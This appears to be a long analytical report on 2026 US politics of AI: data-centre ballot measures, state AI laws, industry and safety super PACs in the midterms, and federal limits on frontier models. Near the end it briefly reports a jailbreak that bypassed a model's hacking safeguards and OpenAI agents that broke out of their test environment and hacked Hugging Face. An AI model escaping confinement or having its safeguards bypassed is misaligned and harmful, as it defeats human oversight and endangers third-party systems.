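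Amazon's claim looks fairly weak. In February the company had not submitted a site plan, and its decision to build depended on an agreement with the city about a pumping station, water and sewer lines, a water tower and a road. The ban's supporters argue that the vote should stop the project because the council never approved that agreement. Even if the lawyers decide that the ban doesn't apply, the council could decline to sign the agreement.

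### Counting the votes of 3 November

Sources disagree about how many ballot measures opponents of data centres won. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports 43 of 44. Evans (2026), in *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*, counts 44 wins, one loss and two undecided out of 47. Ballotpedia's figure, published by Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, is 40 of 41.

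Evans took his total from a consultancy's tracker, which added measures from other lists, election offices and local reporting to Ballotpedia's. Ballotpedia's figure is the best to use because it comes with a breakdown by type and because National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms that officials had counted all 41. Whichever total is used, opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of 940 people that rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

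| What voters did in the 40 measures | Number |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned large data centres, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Banned new ones for six months | 3 |
| Refused a rezoning, a permitted use or a deal with a developer | 6 |
| Required zoning, a local vote or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Gave a non-binding opinion against data centres | 9 |

Only half of the 40 votes stopped construction, and nine have no legal force. Four of the six refusals concerned neighbouring parcels in one town, Wilmington. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where the campaign group Conserve Ohio helped to draft ten charter amendments. Petitions also succeed where people are already angry, so the votes don't represent national opinion.

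Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 in favour of them, so they were not simply voting yes or no out of habit. In an advisory vote in the village of Monroeville, Ohio, 87% opposed allowing a data centre.

### Which projects stopped

The votes mattered most where a company still needed local approval. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, the developer Smartland Energy wanted to build a gas power plant and sell its output to a data centre next door. Residents had already pressured it to withdraw a zoning request, and after 77% voted for a ban, the company wrote that it respected the outcome and would "reflect on this process". Amazon's plan for a 1,000-megawatt campus outside Trenton required the city to annex about 600 acres. The city had dropped the annexation before the vote, and the new 25-megawatt limit rules out the campus. A week after the vote, two zoning boards approved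 a similar restriction for the neighbouring township.

Companies whose projects were further along have mostly continued. Prologis, which is building a 250-megawatt site in Trenton, says the new 25-megawatt limit does not affect its project, according to WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. Wilmington's voters reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres beside Amazon's planned campus, with at least 79% supporting reversal in each vote. The campus is still going ahead, and by late November the city was considering a 20-year agreement to supply it with water, as WCPO's *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center* reported.

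A town that changes its rules after a data centre is proposed can also face a costly lawsuit. Urbana, Ohio, introduced a moratorium and new zoning after the property company Thor Equities had proposed a data centre, and Thor sued. Thor has offered the city $50 million to settle and allow the project, while the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it continues to fight the case, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Urbana's voters then banned data centres above 7.5 megawatts, and it is not yet known how the ban affects the case.

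Local officials can also disappoint voters. Residents of Sprigg Township on the Ohio River won new zoning powers by 53% and asked their trustees on 30 November for a one-year moratorium on large data centres. The trustees took no action and left by the back door while people shouted at them, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026). Amazon's lawyers had written earlier that day to say the company would seek permission to continue under the new rules. In Union, Ohio, the mayor and a data centre's developer presented the project to residents as settled that same evening, and some residents signed a petition to remove the mayor.

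### Whether the industry slowed down

National figures show no slowdown in data centre construction before the vote. The power capacity of data centres under construction in the United States rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, cited in CNA (2026). Over the same period, opposition spread from scattered council meetings to organised ballot campaigns.

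However, the figure counts sites under construction, so it also rises when projects take longer. Many of the sites probably had their permits before opponents organised. If refusals in 2026 reduce construction, the effect may not appear until 2027 or 2028, when work on the refused projects would have begun. Losing Sunbury, for example, would not have changed any construction figure for 2026.

Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro Group told CNA before the vote that developers could shift demand from a blocked site to another one. Developers already face rising costs and waits of several years for grid connections, which would slow the industry even without local opposition. National Law Review reports early market commentary that finished or fully approved data centres are becoming more valuable because local limits protect their owners from new competitors.

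When one town bans data centres, a company can easily move its project nearby as long as other towns will accept it. Bans in many states would make companies compete for fewer sites and might leave them with less computing power than they planned. The effect of local opposition therefore depends mostly on whether state governments also adopt bans.

### Wider moratoriums

Campaigners read the results as a mandate. The environmental group Food and Water Action called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Conserve Ohio asked the Ohio legislature to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year. The new governors of Ohio, Georgia and Texas had campaigned for some kind of pause.

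By June 2026, legislators in six states had introduced bills for moratoriums on data centres, and bills in seven others had failed, according to Bisnow's *SoCal City Decisively Passes First-In-Nation Data Center Ban*. In September, Ohio's Republican majority declined to take up a pause. Oregon has paused some permits for new and expanded data centres. Instead of a ban, Massachusetts chose conditions, and since September its governor has required developers to reach agreements with host towns and to supply their own power or cover its cost.

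Voters may go further than legislators in restricting data centres, but ballot measures can take years. Conserve Ohio wants to put a 25-megawatt limit on data centres into the state constitution. By early October it had about 140,000 of the roughly 410,000 signatures it needed, and the earliest possible vote is in 2027. A group in Massachusetts has proposed a 2028 ballot question that would require two-thirds of local voters to approve each data centre. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a city ban on 15 December. Companies will keep building in the meantime, and the public may have lost interest by the time some of these votes take place.

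### How much of this is about AI

Several of the most active opponents say they have nothing against AI. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organise the Upper Sandusky petition, said she did not oppose AI or development in general but found the industry's conduct "predatory". She thought fairer rules from the start would have reduced opposition. Todd Barstow, who lives beside the Wilmington site, said of the dispute, "It's really about where it's at." The new limits apply to AI and other computing alike, so a 25-megawatt cap also covers a building that stores hospital records.

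The polls support the opponents' account. Quinnipiac found that opposition to a local data centre rose by seven points between March and September 2026, but the share of people who expected AI to harm their daily lives did not rise. If dislike of AI were driving the increase, both should have risen.

In October, 42% of Americans told ABC that AI was good for society, and in Gallup's survey about 70% opposed a data centre nearby. Those shares add up to about 112%, so if the two polls are comparable, at least about 12% of adults think AI is good for society but oppose a data centre nearby.

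Dislike of AI contributes to the opposition. Some of Gallup's respondents gave it as their reason, especially AI's possible effect on jobs, according to Daily Caller News Foundation. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so it is unclear which one mattered. AI's unpopularity probably also makes it harder for a company to argue that a town should put up with noise for the sake of progress. On balance, this looks like a dispute about prices, land and secrecy that dislike of AI makes more intense.

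Better uses of AI probably wouldn't end local opposition, as Nadella's view implies, because a medical breakthrough wouldn't lower electricity bills in Ohio. Companies could do more to reduce opposition by paying for their own power, dropping secrecy agreements and building farther from homes. The day after the vote, a data centre industry group published a "good actor pledge" to operate openly and not strain local power and water. Like the chemical industry's promises after Bhopal, the pledge may mean little without outside inspection.

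### Limits on buildings and control of AI

Local caps on data centres don't restrict which AI models anyone may train or how anyone may use them. The caps are enforceable, and large models need large data centres, but opponents who got everything they wanted from their town would still have no more say over AI than before.

A national limit would be different, because it could cap the total computing power available for training. But companies would still choose how to use the capacity they had, and they might well cut services for ordinary users before cutting the training of their most advanced models.

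Elsewhere in Ohio, the federal government and the Japanese firm SoftBank are planning a campus on federal land near Piketon that would need 10,000 megawatts, 400 times the limit that Sunbury adopted. OpenAI is expected to be the main user. Inside Climate News found little opposition in the surrounding county, which has struggled for decades to attract jobs. Campaigners nearby said that federal ownership made the project hard to challenge.

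## State AI laws and the 2026 US midterm elections

American states have gone further than local caps on data centres by passing laws about AI systems themselves, while Congress has passed no general AI law. Since 2025, much of the AI industry and the Trump administration have tried to take away the states' power to pass such laws. By the 2026 midterm elections, people on both sides were spending millions of dollars to elect candidates who agreed with them.

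### The ten-year ban and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so a few Republican dissenters could remove the ban.

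The most important dissenter was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main champion in the Senate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and creators' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the deal collapsed in a day. That night LawAI, a legal research group, produced an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted. Campaign groups passed it to the Senate leadership, and two figures on the populist right, Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis, reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. Late on 30 June she abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to delete the ban. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed the amendment, which passed 99–1.

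The lopsided vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Two days earlier, a five-year ban had looked likely to pass, and once Cruz gave up on the ban, other senators had nothing to gain by voting for it.

Voters had little direct part in this. American opinion of AI was unusually favourable that summer, and almost nobody named technology as the country's most important problem. The outcome changed because of a few lawyers, campaign groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, some well-connected conservatives, and Republican governors who wanted to keep their states' laws.

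But their arguments worked because they were about children and musicians, and no senator wants to be seen abandoning either group. Blackburn would accept the ban as long as it spared the laws protecting them. Transformer therefore credited the victory more to anti-tech groups in general than to AI safety advocates, and guessed that a ban only on state rules about extreme risks would have passed. That guess can't be tested, but it fits the terms Blackburn accepted.

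### California, New York and the president's order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on those extreme risks, SB 53, in September 2025. The state senator who wrote it, Scott Wiener, had also written a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, written by the state legislator Alex Bores, which imposes similar duties. Both laws give outsiders some evidence for judging whether a company deserves trust, which is roughly what O'Neill wanted from accountability, but neither limits what a company may build.

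House Republican leaders tried that autumn to add a new ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. Trump then signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. The order told the Justice Department and other agencies to find and challenge such laws, and to consider withholding broadband money and other grants from states that kept them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, promised to leave child safety laws alone, after the Senate ban had failed over that issue.

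Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order can't block state laws. Only Congress or the courts can override a state law, so the order depended on lawsuits and threats. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia instead campaigned against AI money and won his state Senate contest in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

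In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state AI rules with a national law and published a framework for it. The framework proposed leaving copyright disputes over AI training to the courts and protecting households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. Republicans in Congress disagreed about how far regulation should go, especially to protect children. Reporter.gr's *Λευκός Οίκος και Κογκρέσο σε ρήξη*, a Greek report on an Axios conference that month, contrasts Senator Josh Hawley, who wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors, with Representative Kat Cammack, who played down a court verdict against social media companies over addictive products.

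Congress left for the election campaign without passing any of this. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that even a comprehensive proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drew little interest from either party's leaders. Democrats expected to win at least one chamber and were content to wait. State laws survived these sixteen months mainly because federal law is hard to change, which usually helps the companies but this time worked against them.

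### The two networks of super PACs

The industry reacted to its defeat in the Senate by preparing for the next elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. According to Citation Needed's tracker, the network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, and the whole arrangement copies one the cryptocurrency industry had built.

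Its opponent, Public First, wants stricter safeguards. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. WYSU (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal protections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the super PAC $1 million. So the contest was partly over regulation and partly between the two leading American AI companies.

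Leading the Future's advertising often had little to do with AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on a television ad for Chris Gober, who went on to win a Republican nomination in Texas. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), its closest reference to AI was praise for his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". This suggests the group did not think its view of AI was popular.

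### Alex Bores's defeat

The networks fought mainly over one seat in Manhattan. When Bores and Wiener announced in October 2025 that they were running for Congress, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that the industry would try to make an example of them, but also that rich supporters of AI safety would help them. Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign.

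Bores's district is safely Democratic, so the June primary effectively decided who would represent it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, was a protégé of the retiring congressman and had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose lighter regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, which he took as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused Bores's loss. The attacks may still have hurt Bores, and other state legislators may now hesitate to write a similar law.

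Leading the Future lost support over its part in the race. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Wiener won his seat in November.

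### Why the spending figures differ

Published figures for the networks' spending range from about $50 million to well over $100 million. Most are compatible because they cover different groups, races and dates. Leading the Future said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The figure for its spending in primaries comes from UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch article.

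| Amount | Whose money | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Leading the Future and affiliates | Money it said it had raised by April | Axios |
| $75.1 million | Leading the Future's super PACs | Money raised, from a tracker of campaign finance | Citation Needed |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | All spending | NDTV Profit |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future | Spending in primaries | UA.News |
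| About $10 million | Leading the Future | Spending in the general election | Stan |
| More than $63 million | Public First | All spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks | Spending in primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

Leading the Future raised $75.1 million and spent $54 million, which leaves about $21 million. That matches the "just over $20M" it reportedly had left after the election, so the figures for money raised and spent are probably the most reliable. The $140 million figure seems to include pledges, and perhaps money that went to the nonprofit. Spending on primaries and the general election adds up to only about $37 million, so roughly $17 million must have gone elsewhere, for example on state candidates and staff.

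The two networks together spent about $117 million. The $79 million figure is lower mainly because it excludes state races and any spending by the groups on general publicity. Both totals are much smaller than the $445 million that Elon Musk alone put into the elections.

### South Carolina and the November results

The networks largely withdrew from competitive races after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The main exception was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in the final weeks. Some reports give a lower figure because they count only one committee or stop at an earlier date. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state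 that Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republicans in competitive House races, one in Montana and one in North Carolina, and both lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. We can learn almost nothing about AI from these totals because so many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its money.

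Party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported lost. The Democrats whom Public First supported did better, but it was a very good year for Democrats. One of them, Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a Republican-held seat in the House.

### How much voters cared

In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The poll is the best measure so far of how much these issues mattered to voters, and its figures are much higher than the 2025 polls suggested. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited the poll to support its headline.

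Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) explains that the firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of media companies, so similar findings on different networks don't independently confirm each other. In the same polling, nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, but they could give that rating to as many issues as they liked. When Navigator Research limited people to five priorities in October, only about a fifth included AI.

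In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, and about four in ten wanted their vote to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

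Advertising is another sign of salience. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general election ads about data centres, almost all of them negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Democrats and their allies accounted for about $140 million, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Few voters can have seen data centres defended as heavily in a competitive race. Candidates don't usually spend this much on a subject unless their own research suggests it moves votes. The ads may also have made voters care more, so the campaign could account for some of the 56%.

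### Did AI decide the result?

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI "skeptic") to 5 (AI "booster"). The day after the election, it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. It concluded that the members most supportive of AI were the most likely to lose.

We can't draw that conclusion without also knowing what share of all Republicans defending close seats were boosters. Suppose 40 Republicans defended close seats and 15 lost, 13 of them boosters. The table shows how the interpretation of those losses changes with the number of boosters among the 40.

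| Boosters among the 40 | Boosters who lost | Others who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13 of 35 (37%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 20 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Being a booster made no real difference in the first case and was close to a career-ending choice in the second. Newsweek did not publish the number needed to tell which case applies, but the first looks closer to the truth. Newsweek gave congressional Republicans an average score of 3.64 on data centres, on the booster side of the scale, against 1.97 for Democrats. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, which sorted 256 members by their public statements, also found a strikingly partisan pattern. If most Republicans are boosters, most defeated Republicans would be too, even if being a booster had no effect on their races.

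Many of the 13 were also in danger regardless of their views on AI. Gabe Evans of Colorado and Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa had each won in 2024 by less than one percentage point. In November, Democrats won the national House vote by 56% to 42%, the biggest margin for either party in 50 years, and took 47 Republican seats, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). Newsweek's early count of 15 therefore missed many Republican losses. A proper test would compare how much ground AI boosters and sceptics lost in districts that had voted alike in 2024.

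Newsweek wrote that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two out of five is 40%. It seems to have counted Graham as the third because of the industry money behind her, which is not the same as a booster score. Ashley Hinson of Iowa, one of the losing Senate candidates it named as a booster, was a House member running for an open seat.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers better evidence that the issue helped Democrats. The survey researchers who wrote it polled 1,000 adults in August. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Causation could still run the other way, since Trump had loudly promoted data centres,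 which gave people who disliked him a reason to dislike them too.

In an exit poll published by the environmental group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). This lead is not surprising, because voters preferred Democrats on almost everything except immigration (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026).

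The Texas results suggest that a candidate's position on data centres was not decisive. Governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new permits for data centres as opposition grew. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, also changed his position. Both lost, Abbott to Gina Hinojosa, who called his pause one "in name only". Voters may not have believed the two men had changed their minds, or may have voted against Republicans for other reasons. The CBS exit poll also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

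AI almost certainly did not give Democrats control of the House, and it probably did not give them the Senate. By a rough calculation, if data centres persuaded a plausible two in every hundred voters to switch from a Republican to a Democrat, that added four points to the Democrats' lead. Without those switches, Democrats would still have won the House vote by 10 points, more than in 2006 or 2018. They won 56 Senate seats, so they would have kept their majority unless AI decided at least six of those races.

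The AI issue may have decided individual contests. Trump won the national vote by 1.5 points in 2024, so a 14-point Democratic win was a swing of 15 or 16 points. The same swing in South Carolina would have left Graham about two points ahead. She did worse than that, and the ads calling her "Data Center Darline" are a plausible reason, but so are the quality of the two candidates and other factors particular to the state. The national swing can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, because his opponent was also a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns against the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against him, but he had already come close to losing to challengers from the left several times.

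### What the new Congress can do

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate. They can stop a federal ban on state AI laws, unless they agree to one in exchange for strong national rules. They can also investigate companies, since committees can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Passing a law is harder because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

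AI is not a top priority for Democrats either. WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* describes a 100-day agenda of lowering living costs, reversing cuts to Medicaid (the health programme for poorer Americans) and investigating Trump. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions.

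Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* describes two existing proposals at opposite extremes. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards agency write voluntary guidelines for tracking AI agents. A bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator exists. The Stop Rogue AI Act could probably become law, but the Sanders-Casar bill has no realistic chance of surviving a veto.

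Hawley's GUARD Act is a better prospect for a binding rule. It would ban AI companion chatbots for minors and make chatbot companies check users' ages. By April, twelve other senators had sponsored it, including four Republicans. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) criticizes the bill but judges it the most likely of the current AI bills to pass. With Hawley and at least three of those four Republicans, a united Democratic party would reach 60 votes. Trump might find a child safety bill awkward to veto because his own order on state laws exempted child safety. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have another bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department before release, but it has attracted far less support.

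Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the defence budget, so that he would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. Republicans tried this to pass their ban on state AI laws. Companies would have an incentive to negotiate because they want one national set of rules, and the voluntary promises in the White House Accord of September 2026 do not override state laws.

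States are likely to act sooner. Democrats took six more governorships, bringing their total to 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State attorneys general enforce many state AI laws and would defend them if the Justice Department sued under Trump's order. Republican states may not be much easier for the industry. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose.

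## Government control and calls for a slowdown of the most advanced AI in 2026

State laws such as California's SB 53 require the largest AI companies to publish safety plans but don't stop them from releasing models. The federal government went further in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for eighteen days. In the autumn the heads of the leading companies asked for slower development, and most Americans agreed with them. The government responded with a voluntary agreement.

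### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans want to slow AI development and very few want to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use models to harm others. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

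In a late September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*).

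The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can agree that the country should stay ahead of China without making it a priority. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September asked people to choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The wording favoured the first answer, though, because few people would argue for developing AI irresponsibly.

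A slowdown gets less support. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while about a third had no view. At least 18% of adults therefore put safety first without calling a slowdown good (73 − 55 = 18). Support for a pause was lower still in a Public First poll for Politico, with 48% in favour and 31% preferring to continue. People who voted for Trump in 2024 split 44% to 40%, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). A pause would be much stricter than any measure Trump has considered.

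One third of Americans told ABC News in October that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). Similarly, 37% of people in the Public First poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so, and another 26% called the risk moderate. The total of 63% is close to the 64% of voters who told David Shor that AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. Public First interviewed people only days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so some of this fear may have been new and may not last.

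### The June order and the eighteen-day ban

The Trump administration came into office opposed to AI regulation, but the hacking ability of new models worried its security officials. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model earlier in 2026 because of this ability. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate within the administration before President Trump signed the order on 2 June.

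The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals almost entirely with computer security. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles codebreaking and cyber defence, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

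The order says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Companies influenced the terms. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

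Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a power it already had under export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model on general release, and Mythos 5, the more powerful model underlying it. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

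The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguards that stop users from reaching a model's hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon had found it, according to a statement from Anthropic published by MLex (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access to Mythos 5 was initially restored only for American organisations.

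By then, OpenAI had confirmed that it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it acted under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. In early August, the leading companies accepted a framework for government reviews that was not made public, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

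### Why the government acted in June

Security fears best explain the government's actions. The order is about hacking, the export directive followed a report about hacking, and the administration eased the restrictions once Anthropic improved its safeguards against hacking.

The main rival explanation for the ban is the government's feud with Anthropic. The company had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were "not that seriously spooked by the model" and were using the law against a company they disliked. If other companies' models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, it is hard to see why only Anthropic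 received a ban.

But two weeks later the administration pressed OpenAI, which it had not blacklisted, to hold back GPT-5.6. A feud with Anthropic can't easily explain that, though it may explain why officials sent Anthropic an abrupt legal order but apparently reached an understanding with OpenAI. Anthropic's own publicity probably contributed too. Kahn quotes a security researcher who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

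Public opinion explains much less. Eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI in December 2025, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, yet the administration spent that month trying to remove state AI laws. Opinion was similar in June, but the models had become better at hacking. AI became a much more prominent issue only in September, after Coxon resigned.

The government's secrecy also suggests that it was not seeking credit from worried voters, since it would then have advertised its new rules. Instead, it classified its tests and did not publish the framework. In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the framework's release (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). They wrote that it "must be public" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition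 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain it.

Public opinion may still have made the measures easier to impose, since few voters were likely to punish the president for being too strict with an AI company. But the administration imposed its toughest limit on AI five months before the elections, when most voters cared little about the issue. This counts against the claim that strict control requires public hostility to AI.

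The June measures also gave the government only narrow control. The export directive was enforceable, but it restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop anyone from training a stronger one. The reviews are officially voluntary, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that they amount to compulsory approval, because companies now know what can happen to them if they release a model without it. The pressure works, but no published rule specifies what a model must do to pass. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

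### The companies ask for a slowdown

During a test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their confined environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of AI that automates AI research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

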